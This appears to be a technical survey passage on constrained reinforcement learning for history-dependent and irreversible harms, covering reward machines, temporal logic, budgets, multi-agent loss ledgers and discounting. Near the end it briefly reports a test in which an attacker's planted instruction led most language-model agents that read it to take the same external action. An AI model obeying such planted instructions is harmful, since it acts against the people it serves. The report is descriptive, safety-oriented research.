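*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives such automata a standard form for reinforcement learning. A *reward machine* has a finite set of memory states, including a start state, and a list of relevant events. A *labelling function* maps each step to the events that occurred in it. The machine then outputs a reward and moves to its next memory state, both determined by those events and its current memory state. For a harm, it can output a cost instead.

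Their running example is a robot that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The environment's state is just the robot's location. The machine works like this:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Robot reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| Start | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | End | 1 |
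| Has coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

The agent earns 1 for walking into the office with coffee and nothing for walking in without it, so the reward is Markov only in the location and the machine state together. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that these pairs are the states of an ordinary Markov decision process, in which every policy has the same expected return as before. Standard algorithms therefore work without changes.

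This machine is a rather weak safety rule, because a robot that breaks a decoration scores 0, the same as one that stands still. If the robot cannot deliver the coffee, it has no reason to avoid the decorations. A designer who cares about the decorations themselves would have the machine output a separate cost for breaking one.

A reward machine with a single state can reproduce any Markov reward. With more states, it can reproduce any reward that depends on the past only through a finite number of patterns that regular expressions can describe, including sequences, loops and conditions. It can't count without limit, so a fine that keeps rising with every earlier offence would need a new machine state for each offence. Adding a running total to the environment's state works better for such a fine.

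Ordinary reward machines can also encode only deterministic rewards, so *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to random ones. This restriction matters little for a limit on expected cost, since the machine can output the average harm of an event, but it matters more for a limit on the chance of a very high total cost.

Knowing the machine also lets an agent learn more from each step. If the agent sends half B when nothing else has gone out, it can look up what the same message would have cost in the other three memory states and train on all four cases. It learns that sending B after A costs 10 without ever leaking the password. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these *counterfactual experiences*. They prove that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, still converges to an optimal policy when trained on them, provided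 it stores its estimates in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. With ten pairs, though, a single message would generate about a million such cases.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) measures how much knowing the machine helps. In small office mazes, an algorithm that was given the machine and modelled it separately from the environment needed about a hundredth as many samples as the best earlier methods, and in one case about a thousandth.

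### Temporal logic

Drawing an automaton by hand is tedious for complicated rules. *Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, allows the designer to write the rule as a formula, which software then turns into an automaton. A formula combines statements about a single moment with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and operators for time. G means "always", F "eventually", X "at the next step" and U "until". The rule that the file agent may not edit a file before its owner consents is

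$$(\neg\,\text{edit}\ \ \mathsf{U}\ \ \text{consent}) \;\lor\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg\,\text{edit}.$$

The rule needs its second part, G ¬edit, because "until" also requires that the owner eventually consents. Without G ¬edit, an agent whose request the owner refused would break the rule even if it left the file alone. The password rule is G ¬*A* ∨ G ¬*B*, where *A* and *B* stand for sending each half of the password. It requires at least one half to stay private for ever.

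Even specialists can make mistakes when translating formulas into automata. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), the first proposal to use LTL as an objective for an agent without a model of its environment, published in 2014, produced automata that were not entirely correct. Other researchers found counterexamples five years later and repaired the method.

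An LTL formula is either true or false of an infinite trajectory, and the usual objective is to maximise the probability that it is true. This makes some rules impossible to learn with a guarantee. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use the standard "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The user picks a tolerance and a confidence level, and after some finite number of trials the algorithm must produce a policy within that tolerance of the best, with at least that confidence. They prove that this is possible for exactly those formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps. Formulas that use "always" or "eventually" usually don't meet this condition.

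One example has a starting state, a good state and a bad state, and the agent must never reach the bad one. One action leads to the good state with probability *p* and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The other leads to the bad state with the same probability and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The agent doesn't know which action is which. In *N* trials, its chance of seeing any move is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With *p* at one in a million and 10,000 trials, that is about 1 per cent, so the agent has to guess about 99 times in 100. If it guesses wrong and keeps choosing the bad action, it is certain to reach the bad state over an infinite run. More trials would help for this *p*, but for any number of trials, *p* can be so small that the agent will probably still have to guess.

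If the rule covers only the next 1,000 steps, the wrong action has about a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking it, which may well be within the tolerance. Discounting has a similar effect, so a discounted reward machine with a known set of states avoids the impossibility result, but it gives less weight to late leaks.

Yang and colleagues list other options, including assuming more about the environment and replacing the formula with a substitute that is easier to learn. Many published algorithms use such a substitute. These substitutes have extra settings, and the best policy for the substitute is certain to be best for the formula only in a limit that those settings never reach. For most real jobs, a long but finite deadline seems more honest, since the company can at least say what the guarantee covers.

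### Comparing 17 formalisms

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, including Markov rewards, reward machines and linear temporal logic (LTL). By its strict standard, one formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can rank all policies in every way the other can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

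Memory helps by this standard, because reward machines and LTL can both express the "exclusive or" that no Markov reward can. For example, if the task is to store two halves of a password on different servers, a reward machine only has to record where the first half went and give a reward when the second half goes to a different server.

But LTL can express some rankings that reward machines can't. In the example that Subramani and colleagues use to prove this, the agent starts in a safe state. One action keeps it there, and the other moves it permanently to a second state. Let α be the probability that a policy chooses to move at each step. The LTL rule "never enter the second state" gives a score of 1 if α is 0, and a score of 0 for any larger α, because the agent will eventually move. If a reward machine instead assigns a cost of 1 for entering the second state, with γ = 0.99, the expected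 discounted cost is α/(1 − γ(1 − α)).

| Probability α of moving at each step | Probability of never entering | Expected discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

No other choice of rewards would remove the difference. A reward machine has finitely many states, so its rewards are bounded, and discounting makes the distant future almost irrelevant. A tiny α barely changes what happens in the near future, so the machine's score changes continuously with α. If all policies with α above 0 tie, the policy with α = 0 must tie with them.

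LTL's ranking is not obviously better here, because it ranks an agent that leaks a secret once in 10,000 steps, on average, no higher than one that leaks it immediately. The jump also depends on the run being infinite. If the job has a fixed last step, the probability of ever entering the second state falls smoothly to zero as α does.

LTL's own limitation matters more for measuring harm. A formula can give a trajectory only two scores, so in a deterministic environment it can't put three deterministic policies in strict order. It can distinguish leaking the password from not leaking it, but it can't also rank a slow night between the two. A reward machine can easily rank all three, and so can an ordinary Markov reward when the environment's state holds enough information.

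Subramani and colleagues find no formalism that is both among the most expressive and easy to optimise. Reward machines, LTL and three others can each express rankings of policies that none of the other four can. The most expressive formalisms can express all of these rankings, but they require a lot from the designer or the algorithm. One applies an arbitrary function to the expected totals of many separate rewards. To express everything it can, it needs a reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 100,000 reward functions in an environment with 100 states and 10 actions. The most expressive formalism of all lists the ranking of every policy.

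Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that they suspect the claim about difficulty but have not proved it, and they leave the trade-off between expressive power and tractability to later work. A formalism can also be hard to solve in general but manageable in the cases people need. For example, one of the more expressive formalisms allows any ranking of policies that depends on several expected totals. This includes the CMDP, and a small CMDP with a single limit is easy to solve.

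### Specifying and observing the memory

The machine or formula has to specify which past events count, and in most of this work an engineer writes it. *RM-VLM* (2026) instead builds the machine from a task description in ordinary language, and *ILCL* (2025) infers temporal rules from demonstrations.

A correct machine still depends on a labelling function that recognises the events. In the password example, the function must detect half A in a message even if the agent has reworded or encoded it. Labelling errors do more damage here than in a Markov cost. Suppose the detector catches 95 per cent of disclosures, independently of one another, and the agent sends each half once. The machine registers the full leak only if the detector catches both halves, which happens about 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise records a cost of zero. By comparison, a detector that misses 5 per cent of slow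 nights understates that harm by only 5 per cent.

The agent also has to see the memory that determines its costs. Suppose that on each of two nights an outsider asks for half A or half B, with equal probability. Granting a request earns 1, but the agent must never reveal both halves. An agent that can see what it has already sent grants the first request, and grants the second only if it is for the same half, which earns 1.5 on average. An agent that faces the same costs but sees only the date and the current request can earn at most 1 on average, for example by always sending A and always refusing B.

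*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) covers the case where the agent doesn't see the full state of the environment. Adding a perfect machine state to what the agent observes makes its problem Markov in the observation and machine state together, if the labels depend only on observations. Subramani and colleagues study only policies without memory, but note that their negative results also hold for policies that remember the past.

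Recent experiments suggest that a small memory adds little computing time. In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) translate each LTL rule into an automaton that emits a cost whenever the agent violates the rule. They add up these costs and adjust the penalty coefficient λ during training. In a driving simulator, the agent also observes the automaton's state. Training took about 4 per cent longer than unconstrained training in a navigation task and about 1 per cent longer in the simulator.

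The evidence that the memory made the agents safer is less clear. In the navigation task, where a typical rule is to avoid blue zones until reaching a green one, a constrained agent without the memory earned the highest reward, 23.2 against about 18, but had a violation cost of 57. Zhang and colleagues don't report the violation cost for their own agents in that task. In the simulator, their stricter version had a collision rate of 0.14, compared with 0.26 for unconstrained training, but each group had only three training runs and a spread of about 0.11. One version with a rule against collisions and no temporal rules did about as well as their looser version. Its collision rate was 0.19 against 0.17, and it completed slightly more of the route.

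*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) includes a more direct test of history-dependent safety. A simulated robot must stay out of a region until it reaches its first goal, after which the region is harmless. The paper's method, which adds the automaton's state and current goals to what the agent observes, succeeded in 60, 98 and 88 per cent of trials with three types of robot. A reward-machine method succeeded in 2.5 per cent of trials with one robot and in none with the other two.

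The methods in that comparison differ in several ways. The new method also learns from failed attempts by treating whatever the robot reached as if it had been the goal. Without this technique, its success rate across nearly all the tasks fell from 92 to 13 per cent, so much of its advantage does not come from how it represents harm.

In a second ablation, Manganaris and colleagues kept the memory and changed only the constraint. Their method predicts whether the agent will violate the rule at any point in the future. When they replaced this with a limit on the discounted sum of violation costs, success on the tasks with safety rules fell from 75 to 5 per cent, even with the best of the four limits they tried. In principle, a limit of zero on that sum also forbids every violation. They say the gap comes from learning, because predicting a long sum of future costs is harder than predicting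 whether a violation will occur.

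## Harms that build up to a threshold

Some harms depend on the past only through a total that has built up, such as the disk space that the file agent's temporary copies take up. Each copy adds a fixed number of gigabytes, so the total is additive. Whether the harm is also additive depends on how it grows with the total.

Suppose that each of two steps adds 2 to a running total *x*:

| Harm at total *x* | Example | One step | Both steps | Interaction |
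|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: *x* | Storage rented at a fixed price per gigabyte | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Faster than the total: *x*² | A customer's annoyance at repeated emails | 4 | 16 | +8 |
| From a threshold: 10 once *x* reaches 3 | A full disk that stops the accounts system | 0 | 10 | +10 |

Only the proportional harm passes the two-step test, so it is the only one that can be written as a sum of Markov costs when the state leaves out the running total. For a threshold harm, even the sign of the interaction depends on the size of the steps. If each step added 4, the first would fill the disk and the second would do no further harm, so the interaction would be −10.

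If the state does include *x*, the cost of a step can again be the change in harm it causes, and the costs add up correctly in all three cases. The state often includes *x* already. For example, an agent can look up how full a disk is, but it may not be able to look up how many emails a customer has received this month.

### Two policies with the same average

Suppose a disk has 10 gigabytes free. One policy always writes 5. Another writes nothing with probability 0.9 and tries to write 50 with probability 0.1. Both try to write 5 on average, but the second fills the disk in one run out of ten. If the harm were *x*², where *x* is the number of gigabytes a policy tries to write, the average harm would be 25 for the first policy and 250 for the second.

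Here is how the two policies fare under four kinds of limit:

| Limit | Steady policy | Risky policy | Which pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total at most 10 | 5 | 5 | both |
| Probability of exceeding 10 at most 5% | 0% | 10% | steady only |
| Average of the worst 20% of runs at most 10 | 5 | 25 | steady only |
| Total at most 10 on every run | 5 | 50 at worst | steady only |

Tightening the limit on the expected total doesn't help, because any limit low enough to exclude the risky policy (below 5) also excludes the steady one.

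A limit on the probability of excess is often called a *chance constraint*. It suits a threshold harm of fixed size, because the expected harm is then that size times the probability of crossing the threshold. It becomes an ordinary limit on an expected cost if the state includes the running total and the last step costs 1 when that total is above the threshold. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) uses this construction. But a chance constraint doesn't measure how far the total exceeds the threshold, so the risky policy would score the same if it used 5,000 gigabytes instead of 50.

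The average of the worst runs is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. For a total cost *X* and a level α, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{\nu}\Big(\nu + \tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big).$$

The worst 20 per cent of runs correspond to α = 0.8. For the risky policy, the minimum is at ν = 0, which gives 0 + 5 × 5 = 25. This measure reflects the size of an overrun, but the result depends on the share of runs the designer chooses. Over the worst half of runs, the risky policy averages exactly 10 and passes.

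An *almost-sure* constraint requires the final total to stay within a limit on every run, except possibly a set of runs with probability zero. McMahan distinguishes it from an *anytime* constraint, under which the running total must also stay within the limit at every moment. The two are the same when costs can't be negative, but they differ for disk space, since deleting files lowers the total. An agent that writes 8 gigabytes, writes 8 more and then deletes 12 finishes with 4, but it needed 16 before the deletion.

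Requiring every run to stay within a limit can reduce the best achievable reward. In the three-night example, a limit of 1.5 on every run allows only one fast night, so the best reward falls from 6 to 5. If a fault outside the agent's control has a one-in-a-million chance of filling the disk, no policy satisfies the constraint. In that case, it is more realistic to allow a small probability of exceeding the limit.

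### Why a different per-step cost won't help

A designer might hope to keep the original state and find some cleverer per-step cost whose sum curves upwards as the harm does. Skalse and Abate prove that no such cost exists in general. Take two Markov rewards, and let *G*₁(ξ) and *G*₂(ξ) be their discounted totals on a trajectory ξ. Their theorem says that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the two totals rank all trajectories in the same order, then

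$$G_1(\xi) = b\,G_2(\xi) + a \quad\text{for every trajectory } \xi,$$

for some constants *a* and *b*, with *b* positive. The two totals can differ only in scale and zero point, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The theorem rules out a curved harm. Suppose some Markov cost had a total equal to the square of the number of gigabytes used. Squaring keeps non-negative numbers in the same order, so the new total would rank all trajectories as the old one did, and by the theorem it would have to be a straight-line function of the old one. But amounts of 0, 1 and 2 have squares of 0, 1 and 4, which rise by unequal steps. Skalse and Abate draw the same conclusion for the exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic functions that economists use to describe risk aversion. Their intuition is that a Markov reward always has a best policy that ignores what has accumulated so far, whereas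 someone averse to risk may accept a gamble early on and refuse the same gamble later.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a threshold. Using 1 gigabyte and using 2 are equally harmless if both are below it, so ranking trajectories by harm gives a different result from ranking them by amount used. The two-step test covers this case.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the discount factor γ has to be at least 0.5, but some lower bound is necessary. Suppose γ is 0.1 and each step costs 0, 1 or 2. The first step on which two trajectories differ in cost then decides which total is larger, because the difference there is at least 1 and all the later steps together can shift it by at most 2 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.22. Raising the highest cost from 2 to 3 changes no ranking, even though no scale and shift turns 0, 1, 2 into 0, 1, 3. The exact bound hardly matters in practice, because γ is usually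 0.9 or more.

A more important qualification is that the theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those the environment makes impossible. Where only some sequences can occur, as in the tree-shaped environment, a Markov cost may still reproduce a curved harm. Adding the running total to the state works for the same reason. The recorded total can't go from 3 to 9 in a step that adds 1, so the costs don't have to make sense for a sequence where it does.

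### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

The *budget* is the amount of cost still allowed before the total reaches its limit. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add it to the state and then remove the constraint from the problem. (The name is short for "safety augmented".)

The agent starts with a budget *z*₀ equal to the limit *d*. After a step with cost *l*ₜ, the new budget is

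$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l_t}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing the remaining budget by γ adjusts it for the next step, when each unit of cost counts for less. With γ = 0.8 and a limit of 1.5, a slow server on the first night leaves (1.5 − 1)/0.8 = 0.625, so a second slow night would take the budget below zero. If the agent works gently on the first night, the budget grows to 1.875 and covers slow servers on both later nights, with about 0.12 left at the end. This rules out the same plans as the discounted CMDP, but the agent can now check the limit as it goes along.

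Sootla and colleagues then change the objective so that each step has its usual reward while the budget is at least zero and an infinite penalty once it is negative. An ordinary learning algorithm can search for the best policy in the enlarged state, and any optimal policy with a finite expected penalty stays within the limit with probability one. Real training needs a finite penalty, which only approximates this guarantee.

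Sootla and colleagues tested the method on simulated pendulums, a robot arm and a navigation task. In one pendulum task, they added budgets to three standard algorithms, and none of the test runs went over the limit. Some runs did go over with versions that adjusted a penalty coefficient λ, and with another standard method for constrained learning. On a double pendulum, the methods that limited the average cost met their limit by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so their total costs varied widely between runs. The budget method's guarantee holds only for the exact solution, which learning doesn't always find, and a few runs with a budget went over the limit in the navigation task. Agents with a budget also earned less reward on average in that task than agents with a limit on the average cost.

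When the researchers kept the penalty but hid the budget from the agent, its performance on the double pendulum fell sharply. It left much of the budget unused, apparently because it couldn't tell how much remained. On the single pendulum, hiding the budget made little difference. Every run started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at each moment was similar from run to run. A designer who tried only the single pendulum might conclude that the agent doesn't need to see its budget.

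Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over the limit, but the number rose again at penalties of 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this rise to numerical problems in training.

Because the limit is the starting value of the budget, one policy can work for many limits. Agents trained with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 stayed within limits of 40 and 80 in later tests, while agents trained only with a budget of 60 occasionally went over. The method doesn't prevent overruns during training, and each further constraint adds another number to the state. Similar methods exist for language models.

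### How hard it is to find the best policy

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) shows how much an agent can lose by ignoring its running total. Suppose the first night's work uses either 0 or 10 gigabytes, with equal probability, and the agent can't influence which. On the second night it may do a valuable job that needs 10, and the total must never exceed 10. An agent that knows how much it has used can accept the job half the time, while one that doesn't know must always refuse it. The loss grows with the job's value, so a policy without a record of the total can be worse by any amount.

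For any randomised policy that respects an anytime limit, there is a deterministic policy that also respects it and earns at least as much. A company can therefore rule out randomised policies without earning less.

Finding the best policy is harder. A limit on an expected total leads to a linear program, but McMahan and Zhu prove that the anytime version is NP-hard even with one state, two actions and a single limit. This is because it contains the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. For the file agent, the items are jobs and the weights are gigabytes. With two or more limits, even finding a policy that respects them all can be NP-hard, although it is trivial if the agent can always do nothing at zero cost.

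The difficulty depends on how many running totals the agent might reach. If every step costs 0 or 1, a 100-step job has only 101 possible totals, and the enlarged problem is easy to solve. If 15 optional jobs each use a different, irregular amount of space, there can be 2¹⁵ = 32,768 totals. McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute on random problems of that size.

Rounding the costs reduces this number. For a problem with *H* steps and a permitted excess of ε, the method rounds each cost down to a multiple of ε/*H*, so the errors add up to at most ε. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that obeys the limit exactly, but it may exceed the limit by up to ε. Problems with 100 steps took about two seconds with a permitted excess of 10 per cent of the budget, and less than a millisecond with 100 per cent, which allows the total cost to reach twice the budget.

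A designer who can't accept any excess can reduce the budget by ε before rounding. The policy then stays within the original limit, but it is only guaranteed to earn as much as the best policy under the smaller budget. If the one valuable job needs exactly 10 gigabytes and the reduced budget is 9.9, the agent may earn nothing. Such cases may be uncommon, since the two versions earned similar rewards even in the worst trials when McMahan and Zhu tested them on random problems with 10 to 50 steps.

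Later results are more encouraging, at least in theory. For a single limit and under mild conditions on the rewards, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives a polynomial-time method for finding policies whose reward is as close as desired to the best possible. It works for anytime and almost-sure limits, and for deterministic policies with a limit on the expected total. McMahan extends polynomial-time approximation to chance constraints and to a fixed number of limits of different kinds, provided the limits may be exceeded slightly. If the number of limits can grow with the size of the problem, even this approximation is NP-hard.

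A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. McMahan's bound on the running time for one limit grows with the seventh power of the number of steps and the sixth power of the number of states. With 100 steps and 100 states, those two factors alone multiply to 10²⁶. An algorithm may run much faster than its bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a practical method for large problems.

### Ruling out actions that the budget can't cover

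An agent can have budget left and still be bound to exceed it, for example if it has started a copy that it can't interrupt, so it helps to know the least budget it can use from here on. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) base a method on this minimum, much as other methods use a safety value function to predict violations at a single moment.

This method learns from recorded data, without trial and error in the real environment. It first ignores the reward and estimates, for each action in each state, the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve after that action. An action is allowed only if this cost is within the current budget. The method then learns to maximise the reward using only allowed actions. It doesn't need a penalty coefficient λ, so it avoids the oscillations that a changing λ can cause.

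In a deterministic environment, subtracting each cost from the budget is enough, because the allowed actions then lead to exactly those deterministic policies that meet the limit. Subtraction fails when events are random. Suppose the budget is 5, the next action costs 1, and a coin toss then decides whether the remaining work costs 0 or 8. The expected total is 1 + 4 = 5, which meets a limit on the expectation. But subtraction leaves a budget of 4 in both cases, so the agent has no allowed action if the remaining work costs 8.

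Brahmanage and Kumar therefore adjust the budget to the outcome. In the example, it becomes 8 after the unlucky toss and 0 after the lucky one, for an average of 4. The agent always has an allowed action, and its expected cost stays within the limit, but the unlucky run costs 9 against an initial budget of 5. In a random environment, a "remaining budget" may therefore limit only the average cost, and a company with a 5-gigabyte disk would need to know whether its budget limits every run or only the average.

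The method kept its average cost within the limit on all 38 tasks in a standard simulated collection, and it outperformed every other method in the main comparison on 16 of them. "Safe" here again means safe on average. In one task, the average cost was 0.79 times the limit with a spread of 2.10, so some results must have been well over the limit.

Brahmanage and Kumar also trained an agent to steer ships through the Singapore Strait, using about two years of vessel movements. The agent received a cost of 1 whenever it came within 555 metres of another vessel. In busy traffic, it had a close-encounter rate of 26 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the human captains on the same routes, and it reached its destination in 88 per cent of trials. Three competing methods had lower close-encounter rates, from 11 to 23 per cent, but reached the destination less often, and the one with the fewest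 encounters never reached it. The other ships in the simulation repeated their historical paths, so the results don't show how real crews would respond to the agent.

### One budget for many agents

A running total can also build up across agents that each see only their own share. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates 50 purchasing agents that work for one company. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate a total loss of $250,000 in a trading day. On average, the company can recover 75 per cent of an order's value by cancelling or reselling. Then a price alert gives all the agents a reason to buy at once.

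When the system checked each order only against that agent's own limits, it approved every order, and the company's loss exceeded its $250,000 tolerance in all 300 runs. The loss averaged 2.4 times the tolerance, rising to 9.7 times with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. This ratio grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of agents because the simulation keeps the tolerance fixed as the fleet expands, though a company with 1,000 purchasing agents might well tolerate a larger loss. With ten agents the same checks were safe, so a company that tested a small fleet would have seen no problem.

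The proposed remedy is a shared ledger outside the agents' control. Before each order, the system charges the ledger with a cautious estimate of the company's loss after any recovery, and it refuses the order if the total would exceed the budget. The estimate is the 95th percentile of the loss, which for these orders is 52 per cent of their value. No run exceeded the tolerable loss at the standard settings, and the average loss was about 48 per cent of that limit. The system approved all the routine orders before the alert but only 14 per cent of the orders during the rush. Once the budget was used up, even routine orders had to wait for a new one.

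A circuit breaker that stops the agents after losses appear works less well, because by then the orders have gone through. With instant information, the loss was 1.03 times what the company could tolerate. When the information was delayed by as long as the rush lasted, the loss was 2.2 times the tolerable amount.

The ledger depends on accurate prices, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler regard pricing as the main unsolved problem. Charging half the correct price led to excessive losses in 32 per cent of runs, and nothing in the ledger showed the error. Charging four times the correct price blocked all but 5 per cent of the proposed value, which is wasteful but at least easy to notice.

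Shared causes are harder to handle. In one test, the event that set off the rush also cut the average recovery from 75 to 25 per cent, as might happen if every buyer tried to resell the same goods. Losses then exceeded the company's tolerance in 59 per cent of runs, even though the ledger total was within budget. An order charged at 52 cents per dollar now lost 75 cents per dollar on average, so a ledger full of such orders would mean a loss of about 1.44 times the limit (0.75/0.52).

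Adding percentiles can be unsafe even when the losses have no shared cause. Suppose two orders each have an independent 4 per cent chance of losing $100 and otherwise lose nothing. The 95th percentile of each loss is zero, so the ledger charges nothing for either. But the chance that at least one fails is about 7.8 per cent, so the 95th percentile for the pair is $100. Averages of the worst 5 per cent of cases are safe to add. The average is $80 for each order and about $103 for the pair, so charging $160 is more than enough. If the orders always failed together, the pair's average would be exactly $160. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler mention this advantage of averaging the worst cases but use percentiles because percentiles are familiar and take little computation to simulate.

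The prices in the simulated rush came from ordinary days, so a better measure of risk would not have been enough unless someone also noticed that conditions had changed. The rush lasted 50 time steps. Raising prices five steps late still left excessive losses in 39 per cent of runs, and raising them ten steps late made no difference.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents act together in this way. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded trajectories from two public tests of language-model agents. In one test, an attacker had planted an instruction where agents with different tasks would all read it. On average, 84 per cent of the agents that encountered the same instruction took the same external action.

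If the company charged crisis prices all the time, the agents would run out of budget on ordinary days. The charge would have to rise from 52 to at least 75 cents per dollar, so the same budget would cover at most about 70 per cent as many orders, and routine orders already use about 85 per cent of it.

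## Harms that cannot be undone

The company can raise a budget or clear a full disk, but it can't bring back a deleted file that has no backup. A step is *irreversible* if no policy can return from the state after it to the state before it. This definition concerns only access to earlier states. How bad the harm is (its severity) and how long it goes on (its persistence) are separate matters:

| Event | Irreversible? | Severe? | Persistent? |
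|---|---|---|---|
| The payroll server crashes, and staff restart it the next day | no | yes | no |
| The agent sends a birthday greeting a day early | yes | no | no |
| A web page has a broken link for a year before anyone repairs it | no | no | yes |
| The agent deletes the only copy of the accounts | yes | yes | yes |

The answer in the first column depends on what the state includes. If it includes the date or a log of everything that has happened, no state recurs and every step is irreversible. A designer therefore has to choose which features of the world must return to their earlier values for a step to count as reversible.

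### A cost paid once, on entry

Irreversibility alone doesn't stop a harm from being additive. Let *B* be the set of states in which the file and all its copies are gone. Since the agent can never leave *B*, the designer can charge it once, on the way in:

$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_t \notin B \text{ and } s_{t+1} \in B \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This cost is Markov. Without discounting, the total is 1 on every trajectory that enters *B* and 0 on all others, so the expected total is exactly the probability of ever entering *B*. A limit of 0.001 therefore lets the agent lose the file in at most one run in a thousand. *B* should also include any states where the loss hasn't happened yet but is inevitable, for example after the start of a wipe that nobody can stop.

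*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) defines risk as this quantity. It assumes that certain error states end the run, and a policy's risk is the probability that the run ends in one of them. *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* (2020) defines risk as the expected total cost of damage over a structure's life. If the structure can fail only once, and the only cost is incurred at the moment of failure, this total is the cost of failure times its probability.

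A designer might instead assign a cost of 1 to every step spent in *B*. In a job of 1,000 steps, deleting the file at the start would then have a total cost about ten times that of deleting it with 100 steps to go. That suits a harm that continues for as long as the file is missing, but not a loss that is equally bad whenever it happens.

### What a lost option is worth

If the reward is correct, it already accounts for the future that the agent gives up. Suppose a file would earn the agent a reward of 2 on each of the next ten nights. A state with the file is then worth 20 more than a state without it, so an agent that maximises total reward won't delete the file to free space worth 5. Subtracting a further 20 for the deletion would count the same loss twice.

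Uncertainty about the file's value adds another reason to keep it. Suppose that deleting it tonight saves 6 in storage and deleting it tomorrow saves 5. The file is worth either 10 or nothing, with equal probability, and the company will find out which tomorrow. Keeping the file for good is worth 5 on average, so deleting it tonight looks better. But the company can also wait, keep the file if it turns out to be valuable and delete it if not:

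$$\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 5 = 7.5.$$

Waiting is worth more than deleting the file tonight, even to a company that doesn't mind risk. Waiting would be worth only 5 if the company learned nothing tomorrow, so the other 2.5 comes from being able to act on what it learns. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this *option value* in a 1974 paper on whether to develop or preserve a natural area. If people preserve the area by mistake, they can still develop it later, but they can't undo development.

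An agent that plans ahead accounts for option value without an extra cost term, as long as its model includes the information that will arrive tomorrow and its reward includes everyone who might need the file. A reward for tidying folders probably omits the accountants who will want an old invoice next year. Penalties for lost options are one response to such omissions.

### Discounting a catastrophe

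The entry cost equals a probability only if nobody discounts it. With discounting, the weight of a deletion can fall to almost nothing within a single job:

| Step at which the agent deletes the file | Weight with γ = 0.99 | Weight with γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| now | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

Suppose the company limits the discounted cost to 0.01, thinking of this as a 1 per cent risk. With γ = 0.99, an agent that is certain to delete the file still satisfies the limit if it does so at step 459 or later.

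The discounted cost is the right number only when γ is the probability that the job continues after each step. If the job has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each step, for example, 0.99 raised to the power *t* is the probability that the agent is still working after *t* steps. The discounted entry cost is then the probability that the agent deletes the file before the job ends. Designers seldom choose γ for this reason, though, and an agent that works for years needs a γ much closer to 1.

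If a job has no end and the entry cost is not discounted, any constant risk per step, however small, gives a total of 1. A temporal-logic rule has the same weakness, and the remedy is again to fix a period and limit the undiscounted probability of a loss within it.

### Adding risks or multiplying chances of survival

Suppose that at each step, the agent has a 0.001 chance of deleting the file if it still exists. The file survives 1,000 steps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the chance of losing it is 63 per cent, whereas adding up the 1,000 risks gives 100 per cent. Over 2,000 steps, the sum is 200 per cent, but the true chance of losing the file is 86 per cent.

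The entry cost avoids this error. Its expected value at step *t* is 0.001 × 0.999ᵗ⁻¹, which shrinks because in more and more runs the file has already gone. The error appears when the designer charges 0.001 at every step regardless, which can happen if a separate model rates the risk of each action, or if a simulator restores the file after every deletion. The sum does at least err on the safe side. It is also nearly right when the total is small: ten steps give 1 per cent by addition and 0.996 per cent in truth. A company that wants to keep the risk below 1 per cent therefore loses almost nothing by adding. (The same arithmetic applies to a thousand agents that take one independent step each, which is a reason for a shared budget.)

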